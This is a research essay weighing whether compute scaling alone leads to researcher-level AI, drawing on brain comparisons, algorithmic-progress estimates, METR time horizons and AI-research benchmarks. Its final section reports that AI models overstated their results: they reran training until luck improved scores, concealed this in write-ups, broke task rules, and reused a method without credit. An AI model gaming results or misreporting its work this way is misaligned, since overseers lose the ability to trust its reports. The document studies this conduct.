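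Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be built, accepts the comparison but thinks Cotra adjusted it in the wrong direction. Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into FLOP, so Byrnes thinks another factor of 1,000 for the inefficiency of machines counts the same thing twice. He expects the right factor to be well below 1. For example, if 30 neurons pass a wave of activity around in a loop, simulating every neuron and connection takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer who understands the circuit's purpose can replace it with a single sine function.

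Byrnes's forecast assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm unlike today's neural networks, and that researchers will be able to understand it. He gave a better than one-in-four chance that optimized, industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of that understanding, and thought training one from scratch might well cost less than $10 million. He estimated that turning rough research code into fast, reliable software would take three to six years. He offered no evidence in that forecast that such a tidy algorithm exists, and the biology could turn out to be a tangle of special-purpose parts.

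Cannell thinks the brain leaves much less room for improvement. He argues that, for its size, it operates within about a factor of ten of the physical limits on energy use. A 2021 graphics chip needed about 300 watts to do a similar number of operations per second to the brain, which uses about 10. Neurons are about a million times slower than computer circuits, but he sees this as a sensible trade because slow signals let the brain use an enormous memory without overheating. If he is right, human-level AI will need roughly as much computation and data as people do.

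That argument is about the energy used per operation. It doesn't show that learning to do research takes 10^24 operations, and Cannell explicitly sets aside the efficiency of the brain's software. For that he compares brains with neural networks and finds that ability generally rises with the total computation used in training. He estimates 10^17 operations for a honeybee, 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a person, and on that basis gave a 75% chance of general AI by 2032. The ranking is suggestive, but he chose the examples himself, and they mix general animal brains with programs that do one thing. He also allowed that new algorithms might be necessary. By his figures, Astra has had the equivalent of 94 human lifetimes of training, so if it still can't do a researcher's whole job, it lacks something other than raw compute.

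### What evolution contributed

A common reply to the charge of inefficiency is that a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a neural network starts with random parameters. On this view, a model's pretraining should be compared with evolution, and its quick learning from examples in a prompt with learning over a human lifetime. Compared with 10^41 FLOP, Astra's training used extremely little computation.

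The small size of the genome limits how much this can explain. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, and each carries two bits:

3 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 750 megabytes

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, much of which has nothing to do with the brain. Llama 3.1 405B's parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have given people anything like the stock of facts and skills, such as calculus or Python, that a model gets from pretraining. But 750 megabytes is plenty of room for the design of a learning system: how neurons connect, how the connections change with experience, and what a child finds rewarding or interesting.

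If people learn efficiently because evolution gave them a better learning algorithm, then the charge that AI algorithms are inefficient still stands. A programmer who had that better algorithm wouldn't have to repeat the evolutionary search. But the algorithm may not be easy to find. Evolution used an enormous amount of computation to find it, though it searched blindly and most of the computation went into keeping animals alive.

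Human evolution also offers some support for scaling. *Brain Efficiency* puts the human brain at about three times the size expected for a primate of human build. Its main parts also exist in other primates, and there was little time for new ones to evolve after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Cannell infers that a larger primate brain, a longer childhood and language were enough to produce science. If so, scaling up a fixed design has already produced researchers once, but that design was the primate brain, so this is weak evidence that scaling up a Transformer will do the same.

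### Copies and brute force

Comparing one model with one person also ignores that a company can train a model once and then copy it. Every human researcher has to learn the job separately, so a million of them use about 10^30 FLOP by the age of 30, five times the training run projected for 2030. If Astra ran as a million copies, each copy's share of the training would be about 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of what one person uses by that age. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon be running, assuming they use cheap models.

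Running a model can also take less computation than running a brain. At 100 tokens a minute, the rate Aschenbrenner assumed for human thought, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, around 1/700 of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Llama couldn't do a researcher's job, and a model that could might need to be larger or to write much more before answering. Still, although models learn inefficiently, there is no sign that they use too much computation per thought.

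Copying makes an expensive training run worthwhile, and a model's knowledge is also far broader than any one person's. This answers the complaint that scaling is uneconomical, but it doesn't rule out a much cheaper approach. Making more copies of a model also doesn't add a skill that the model lacks. Researchers regularly have to learn from one surprising result that took weeks to obtain. A system that needed thousands of such results would struggle however many copies were running, because each result takes time and experimental compute.

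A program that learns inefficiently can still reach a high level of skill. Carlsmith cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from about 4.9 million games against itself, whereas a person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play only about 110,000. AlphaGo Zero went on to beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. It could play as many games as it needed, and each ended with a clear result. Mathematics and programming allow similar practice, but judging which research questions are worth asking doesn't.

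Astra may be the best example so far of an inefficient method succeeding at broader work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model moves AI agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own. Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He has an interest in the answer, and general ability doesn't necessarily include a researcher's judgment. Even so, a method that gets this far can't be dismissed as a dead end just because it uses 940 lifetimes of computation.

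The brain comparison is therefore not enough to establish that scaling is the wrong route. Supporters of that conclusion would also have to show that scaling will run out of money, chips or data before it produces AI at the level of a human researcher, and their strongest argument is about data.

### Words heard and tokens processed

The organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. By age 12, a child has heard 24 to 84 million words, or at most about 110 million tokens. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. That is at least 90,000 times as many tokens as a 12-year-old in a talkative household has heard.

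A researcher has also read a great deal. Someone who hears 7 million words a year until the age of 30, and reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute for 20 of those years, takes in about 320 million words, or a little over 400 million tokens. Astra's text is still at least 23,000 times that amount.

With 10^24 FLOP and 400 million tokens, a person uses about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per token. Astra used at most 9.4 × 10^13, because its text came to more than 10 trillion tokens and part of its compute went to other kinds of training. On these figures, a person uses at least about 27 times as much compute per token. The comparison is loose, because most of a person's computation goes to seeing, moving and other things besides language. But it suggests that people may learn from so little text partly because they do more computation on each sentence, and a model could in principle use extra compute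 the same way.

People also learn from much more than words. Cannell puts a lifetime's sensory input at about 10^16 bits, compared with 10^13 for the text used to train Chinchilla. Even with seven times as much text as Chinchilla, a model would take in less than a hundredth of what a person does. By that measure, people need more data than models. But much visual input is repetitive, and people blind from birth become researchers, so the bit count probably overstates how much useful data a person gets.

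Astra didn't learn from text alone either. OpenAI lists more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video, while a 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours. But the model learned from much of the audio and video through transcripts and captions, which leave out most of what a viewer would see. Neither text nor video lets a learner act and find out what happens, as a child can by dropping a cup again to check. Reinforcement learning lets models do some of this, mainly on tasks that a computer can score.

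OpenAI also trained Astra partly on synthetic data from its own earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This eases the shortage of human text and is another way to use compute in place of data.

### Experiments with less data

The BabyLM competition tested how well a model could learn from roughly as much language as a child hears. Entrants in 2023 could train on at most 100 million words. Thanks to changes in network design and training, the best entries did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The results show that a neural network can learn the structure of a language from roughly that amount of data. However, the tests mostly covered grammar and the meaning of sentences, and involved nothing like the reasoning a researcher needs.

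The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 came from a dataset of about the same size. The team used weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters toward zero, to stop large networks from memorizing repeated text. They found that the best setting was 30 times the usual one. Averaging the predictions of several networks then reduced the loss further than making a single network larger did.

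Averaging many networks takes a lot of computation every time someone uses them. Training a single network, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the group reduced that computation and kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. In a separate experiment that continued training an existing model on mathematical text, the study's methods matched the usual approach with about one-seventeenth of the data. The data savings may therefore be larger for a model that already knows a lot, which is closer to a researcher's situation than learning a language from scratch.

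In early 2026 the research group Q Labs turned the same problem into an open contest called NanoGPT Slowrun, which gives entrants 100 million training tokens and unlimited compute. Within weeks, entrants matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, using about a tenth of the data. They too combined several large networks, with many more parameters than training tokens. The human brain has a similar imbalance, with at least 10^14 synapses and only a few hundred million words to learn from.

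A tenfold saving would close one of the 4.4 orders of magnitude in the 23,000-fold gap. The results come from small datasets, where using each sentence more thoroughly helps most, and they measure how well a model predicts text. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the saving would persist with more data, but nobody has published a test with trillions of tokens. If a fivefold saving held at that scale, the 300 trillion tokens of usable human text that Epoch AI estimates exist would be equivalent to about 1,500 trillion, roughly twice what the Chinchilla formula recommends for the 2030 run.

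These methods save data by using more compute. This counts against the view that scaling is the wrong route, since a developer who is short of text can still benefit from more chips. It doesn't support the strict claim that more compute alone is enough, because models trained the ordinary way began to memorize their data, and the extra compute became useful only when the method changed. Nor do these methods bring researcher-level AI any closer to being feasible with 10^24 FLOP. That would require an algorithm that saves both data and compute, as the brain apparently does.

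## Measurements of how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

AI companies usually improve their training methods and increase their compute at the same time, so a better model alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by comparing models from different years and by retraining old designs.

### Two statistical estimates

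If a model from 2022 has the same loss as a model from 2020 but took a ninth of the compute to train, then training methods became nine times as efficient in two years, or three times as efficient per year. Real models rarely have exactly the same loss, so Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to data on hundreds of language models, in which each parameter and each token of data could become more useful over time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), they conclude that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

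yearly gain in efficiency = 2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

The same calculation for the ends of the range gives 1.8 and 6.3. The common rule that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year comes from this calculation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who set out to explain the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, report that Ho's team estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. The compute used in training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. In orders of magnitude, algorithms contributed 4.3 (38% of the total) and compute contributed 7 (62%).

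This estimate may be wrong because later models had both better methods and more compute, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse in a statistical fit. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that correcting for this might shrink the estimated gain about tenfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so early and late models seldom have a useful test in common. The team took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark:

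score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%, and a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, has a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. GPT-4's ability is estimated at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so their predicted scores on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%. On a harder test, the same gap in ability can mean that one model gets very little right while the other does well.

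The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method with a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points.

To separate compute from methods, the team needed models that differed only in compute. Meta had trained several sizes of model with the same recipe in each of three Llama generations, and for each generation the team fitted a line:

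ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the method. The average k was 0.168, so multiplying compute by ten added about 0.39 units, or 9 ECI points. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer still using last year's method would need about six times the compute to keep up (exp(0.297/0.168)).

The estimate of a sixfold yearly gain has a range from no gain to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope k, which was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A lower slope means that compute helps less, so methods must have contributed more. The Llama 3.1 slope therefore implies a 20-fold gain a year, and the Llama 2 slope a fourfold gain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. For the models with the most efficient methods, instead of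 those with the highest ability, they estimated a ninefold yearly gain, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

The slopes are better evidence on the strict claim that compute alone is enough. The Llama slopes imply that if methods stayed fixed and training compute grew at its long-run rate of 4.3-fold a year, models would gain 4 to 7 ECI points a year. Leading models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so on these figures, growth in training compute would explain at most half of the recent pace.

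### Methods that save more at larger scales

Both estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to test this assumption. Gundlach's team tested it by training small models.

The team began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a modern design and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. In a small Transformer, they varied the activation functions (which shape each unit's output), how the network represents word order, the normalization that keeps its internal numbers in a manageable range, the learning-rate schedule, and the optimizer that adjusts the parameters. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying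 them together gives a 21.7-fold efficiency gain for a modern Transformer over an LSTM, the main kind of language network before 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), up to threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total came to about 76-fold. The gain they were trying to explain was 22,000-fold, nearly 300 times larger.

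The team found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers, and "retro" Transformers with four later changes undone, in sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The modern and retro Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later changes reduced the compute needed by about the same proportion at every size. The LSTMs fell further behind as compute increased. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to get the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. If the trend is extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team takes as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352.

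The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's for dividing compute between model size and data behaves similarly. The two rules are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but Kaplan's wastes more and more compute above them. At the 2023 budget, the team calculates a saving of 3.7-fold. All the other improvements together contribute 2.6-fold:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

With unrounded inputs, the total is 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude.

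The 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation, since the largest LSTM had only 20.5 million parameters. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes 25% larger or smaller. A bigger concern is that nobody may have learned to train large LSTMs well. Researchers long thought the simple optimizer SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

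The team also ran no experiments on data. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate about the study, points out that DeepMind's Gopher matched the open models Cerebras-GPT and Pythia on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, even though Gopher followed Kaplan's inefficient rule. Nothing in Gopher's published design obviously explains this. Better data or more careful engineering might, but Gundlach's experiments would not detect either. A reply in the debate said that the study covers only innovations from 2012 to early 2023, which addresses objections about newer models but not the Gopher example.

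### A worked example

Suppose an old method and a new one have the same reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP. As compute C increases beyond that, the old method's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.075) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−0.1). These exponents are invented for easy arithmetic, though the Transformers in Gundlach's experiments had an exponent of −0.093. If a developer trains the new method with x times 10^16 FLOP, the old method needs x^(0.1/0.075), or x^(4/3), times 10^16 FLOP to reach the same loss. The new method therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of x^(1/3).

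| Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Compute the old method needs (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^16 | none |
| 10^19 | 10^20 | 10-fold |
| 10^22 | 10^24 | 100-fold |
| 10^25 | 10^28 | 1,000-fold |

A researcher who tried the new method at 10^16 FLOP would see no benefit and might well abandon it. If a company adopted it anyway, never changed its methods again, and increased its compute 4.1-fold a year, its efficiency would grow by 60% a year (a factor of 4.1^(1/3)) relative to the old method, but would not grow at all relative to the new one. A statistical study that used the old method as its reference would therefore find steady algorithmic progress in years when nobody invented anything.

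Gundlach and colleagues get a very similar result for real designs. The efficiency of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

The credit can't be divided cleanly between compute and algorithms, because the 352-fold saving required both the invention of the Transformer and a training run large enough to benefit from it. A developer who had settled on the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would have gained much of what the 2024 study counted as algorithmic progress, so compute deserves a larger share of the credit for past progress. But a developer who had kept the methods of 2012 would have needed thousands of times as much compute to match the models of 2023, so the strict claim would have been a poor guide in 2012. Giving compute more credit for the past also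 doesn't strengthen the strict claim about the future, because the scaling laws for Transformers already include the benefit of running them at large scale.

Scale-dependent savings are a bigger problem for the broad claim that compute is enough if algorithms keep improving at their usual pace. Forecasts based on this claim usually multiply the growth in compute by three each year to account for better algorithms. If part of that threefold gain came from compute, these forecasts count that part twice, and it will shrink when growth in compute slows. For a developer who already used an early Transformer, the pretraining methods in Gundlach's accounting improved efficiency at most about tenfold (3.7 × 2.6) between 2017 and 2023, or less than 50% a year. To keep up the threefold pace, researchers would have to find other kinds of improvements, such as better data or reasoning.

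### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and OpenAI's releases since then give a rough idea of how much they added.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 166 |

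GPT-5 came out within six months of GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher, probably with less training compute. Judging by the Llama slopes, OpenAI would have needed roughly 16 to 110 times GPT-4.5's compute to get the same improvement without changing its methods.

The improvement was possible because reasoning methods let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute had also become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and cost about a hundredth as much.

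However, this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute. GPT-5 can reason at length before answering, which uses inference compute that the training figure leaves out. OpenAI was also spending more on experiments. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, the compute used to train that model arguably should be counted too. The benchmarks behind the ECI also emphasize mathematics and reasoning, where long answers help most.

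Two DeepSeek models come closer to a controlled experiment because they share the same pretraining. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had come out a month earlier. Epoch AI gives V3 a score of 133 and R1 a score of 140, so reasoning training and longer answers added nearly 7 points. Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, using about 50 times as much compute for the largest as for the smallest. The largest scored 129 and the smallest 115. Less than 4 of those 14 points came from the last sixfold increase in compute, between the middle and largest sizes.

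OpenAI could have learned more by giving GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, this would have taken too much time and compute, because large models are slow to run on practice tasks. OpenAI also had reason to move quickly, since Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Its choice of a smaller model is therefore weak evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping.

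GPT-6 Astra combined a much larger training run with reasoning. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it an ECI of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. These gaps are small, given that the 90% range for a leading model's score extends about 3 points either way.

Astra's gain also looks ordinary compared with the trend. The top score rose 13 points in the 11 months from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) and 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 1.2 points a month in both periods. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released before Astra, gives a score of 165 for the week Astra came out. Progress on the index did not visibly speed up, even though OpenAI had increased training compute at least 15-fold since GPT-5.

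One explanation is that the additional compute contributed little. Another is that it was needed to keep up the pace, because the gains from reasoning training that took little compute were running out. Epoch AI had predicted in 2025 that post-training could keep growing so quickly for only about another year before it took up a large share of the training budget. The Llama slopes favor the second explanation, since they imply that 15 times the compute should have added 8 to 13 of the 16 points, leaving 3 to 8 for better methods. But the slopes come from much smaller models without reasoning, so this is only suggestive.

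OpenAI changed more than compute when it built GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article in an AI engineering newsletter, calls the model "lightly looped", which usually means information passes through some layers more than once. The article's evidence for this is a post on X, but if the article is right, the architecture changed too. OpenAI also trained Astra partly on data that its earlier models had produced.

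The gains were also uneven. Lee finds that Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reports only a modest rise in accuracy on its test of factual knowledge, but when Astra didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one 51% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This drop probably owes more to how OpenAI trained the model to respond than to the size of the training run.

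From GPT-4 to Astra, compute grew about 47-fold and the index rose by 40 points. Based on the Llama slopes, training compute accounts for 11 to 18 of those points, or between a quarter and a half of the rise. The rest includes the effects of inference compute as well as better algorithms and data, so the total contribution of compute was larger than 11 to 18 points. These estimates don't show how many more points researcher-level AI would need. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models, which had the highest ECI scores, on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

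### What slower growth in compute would do

If compute helps to produce better algorithms, slower growth in compute would hold back progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic improvement. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the size of this effect. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is the time a human would need for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

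Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that themselves need compute. In terms of yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

horizon growth = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = r × growth in experimental compute

The constant γ is the percentage rise in the horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. The constant r depends on how readily experiments lead to better methods and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If companies expand training and experiments at the same rate, the two equations combine:

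horizon growth = γ × (1 + r) × growth in compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and slowed to twofold, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one of the model's assumptions, that γ stays constant as compute increases, by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It levelled off somewhat for the largest models, partly because Meta and Alibaba hadn't increased the amount of data along with model size. The researchers don't consider this result decisive, because they had only two model families and estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The comparison also doesn't test whether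 algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute keeps growing at about its earlier rate until 2028 and then slows. This slowdown would delay the point at which models complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown.

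The length of these delays depends heavily on the assumption about algorithms. In the slowdown considered earlier, growth in training compute fell from 4.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless, overall progress would slow to a little more than half its previous speed. Under Whitfill's model, progress would slow to less than a quarter of its previous speed, and the horizon would take about 30 months to double.

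Gundlach's results give some support to the pessimistic assumption, because if the most valuable methods show their benefits only at large scale, researchers need large experiments to recognize them. But Barnett's catalogue of innovations suggested that a cap on compute wouldn't slow innovation dramatically. The true effect is probably between the two calculations.

The main model also leaves out research labor. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add it as a second input and find the same result if growth in labor slows along with growth in compute. Such a joint slowdown is plausible for human researchers, because the same budgets pay for both. But if AI systems started doing much of the research, labor could grow much faster than the supply of chips. The main model excludes this possibility by assumption, so its forecasts can't count as evidence against the indirect claim that AI will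 find the missing algorithms.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that introduced the time horizon, is more optimistic. It predicts that limits on compute will slow progress "somewhat", but that greater investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. It also predicts that AI research will likely be substantially automated once models can handle tasks that take tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for models that can handle month-long tasks. METR's later study of Anthropic attributes most of a recent speedup to AI's help with research, which suggests that labor does matter.

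## Controlled tests of AI on research work

AI can add to research labor only to the extent that it can do the work. Human AI researchers write and debug code, choose experiments, invent methods and judge what the results mean. Today's models are much better at some of these tasks than others, and several recent tests help show which.

RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early attempt to compare models directly with people. Human experts and AI agents (models connected to tools that let them act over many steps) worked under time limits on seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, and a program scored their solutions. The benchmark mainly tests engineering, because participants are given both the problem and the measure of success.

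### Time horizons

METR later combined RE-Bench with other software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, more than a hundred in all, to estimate each model's time horizon. The method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

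chance of success = σ(slope × (log H − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and σ is the same kind of function Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%, so H is the model's time horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how long the model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate doesn't mean an even chance on every task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably have been quicker.

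When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed the same, at 196 days or 3.6-fold growth a year. Recent growth has been faster, with a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast was much too conservative, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

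The range is so wide because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The results therefore now depend on a few long tasks. The human times for many of these are guesses, because timing even three people on a month-long task means paying for three months of expert work.

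Small choices in the analysis can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it processed the runs. Since May, it has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks.

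Suppose a research project takes four months, or about 700 working hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 700 hours in early 2028 if it doubled every four months, or in spring 2029 if it doubled every 196 days. Allowing for uncertainty in the starting point as well, the date could fall anywhere between spring 2027 and late 2029. That range closely matches forecasts of researcher-level AI, but the projection is for a 50% success rate on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and few four-month research projects fit that description.

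In November METR released a new set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe progress as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though the bar is apparently lower than a design its staff would want to use.

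### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model decides what to try next, separately from how well it codes, because a researcher can be good at the first and poor at the second. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The model then chooses the next step, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed.

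Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them. The tasks include selecting pretraining data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, used the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard.

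The main score compares how much chip time a model and the expert need to get equally good results. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model used 20, the model scores 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

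TasteVal is relevant to the indirect claim that AI will find the missing algorithms. Aschenbrenner guessed that automated researchers could use experimental compute ten times as efficiently as people, and TasteVal measures that efficiency, at least for small problems. Scoring a TasteVal solution usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little random noise. But experiments on a leading model can take thousands of chips, and their results may be much harder to interpret.

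The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly than their efficiency. Measured against the expert's final result, quality doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up. A model's compute score improves if it reaches the expert's best result sooner, but not if it goes beyond that result. So the three-month doubling time shows how quickly models are getting better at reaching a known level, and may be weak evidence of how far they can go past it.

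Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Many followed an existing recipe, others combined known components or modified one, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, and only 8% of them modified a known one. Forty hours on one chip may leave little room for invention, so these results don't show that models are incapable of it.

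The experts were better at judging results. The best of them first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it couldn't reliably tell a small improvement from luck.

### Inventing a method

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent something as good as a recent human discovery. The discovery was SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

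On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the method's much slower training and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check every result, which can take much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

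By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI then gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still couldn't match the original result. So besides any lack of ideas, the models had trouble making a difficult method work, even when its description was available to them.

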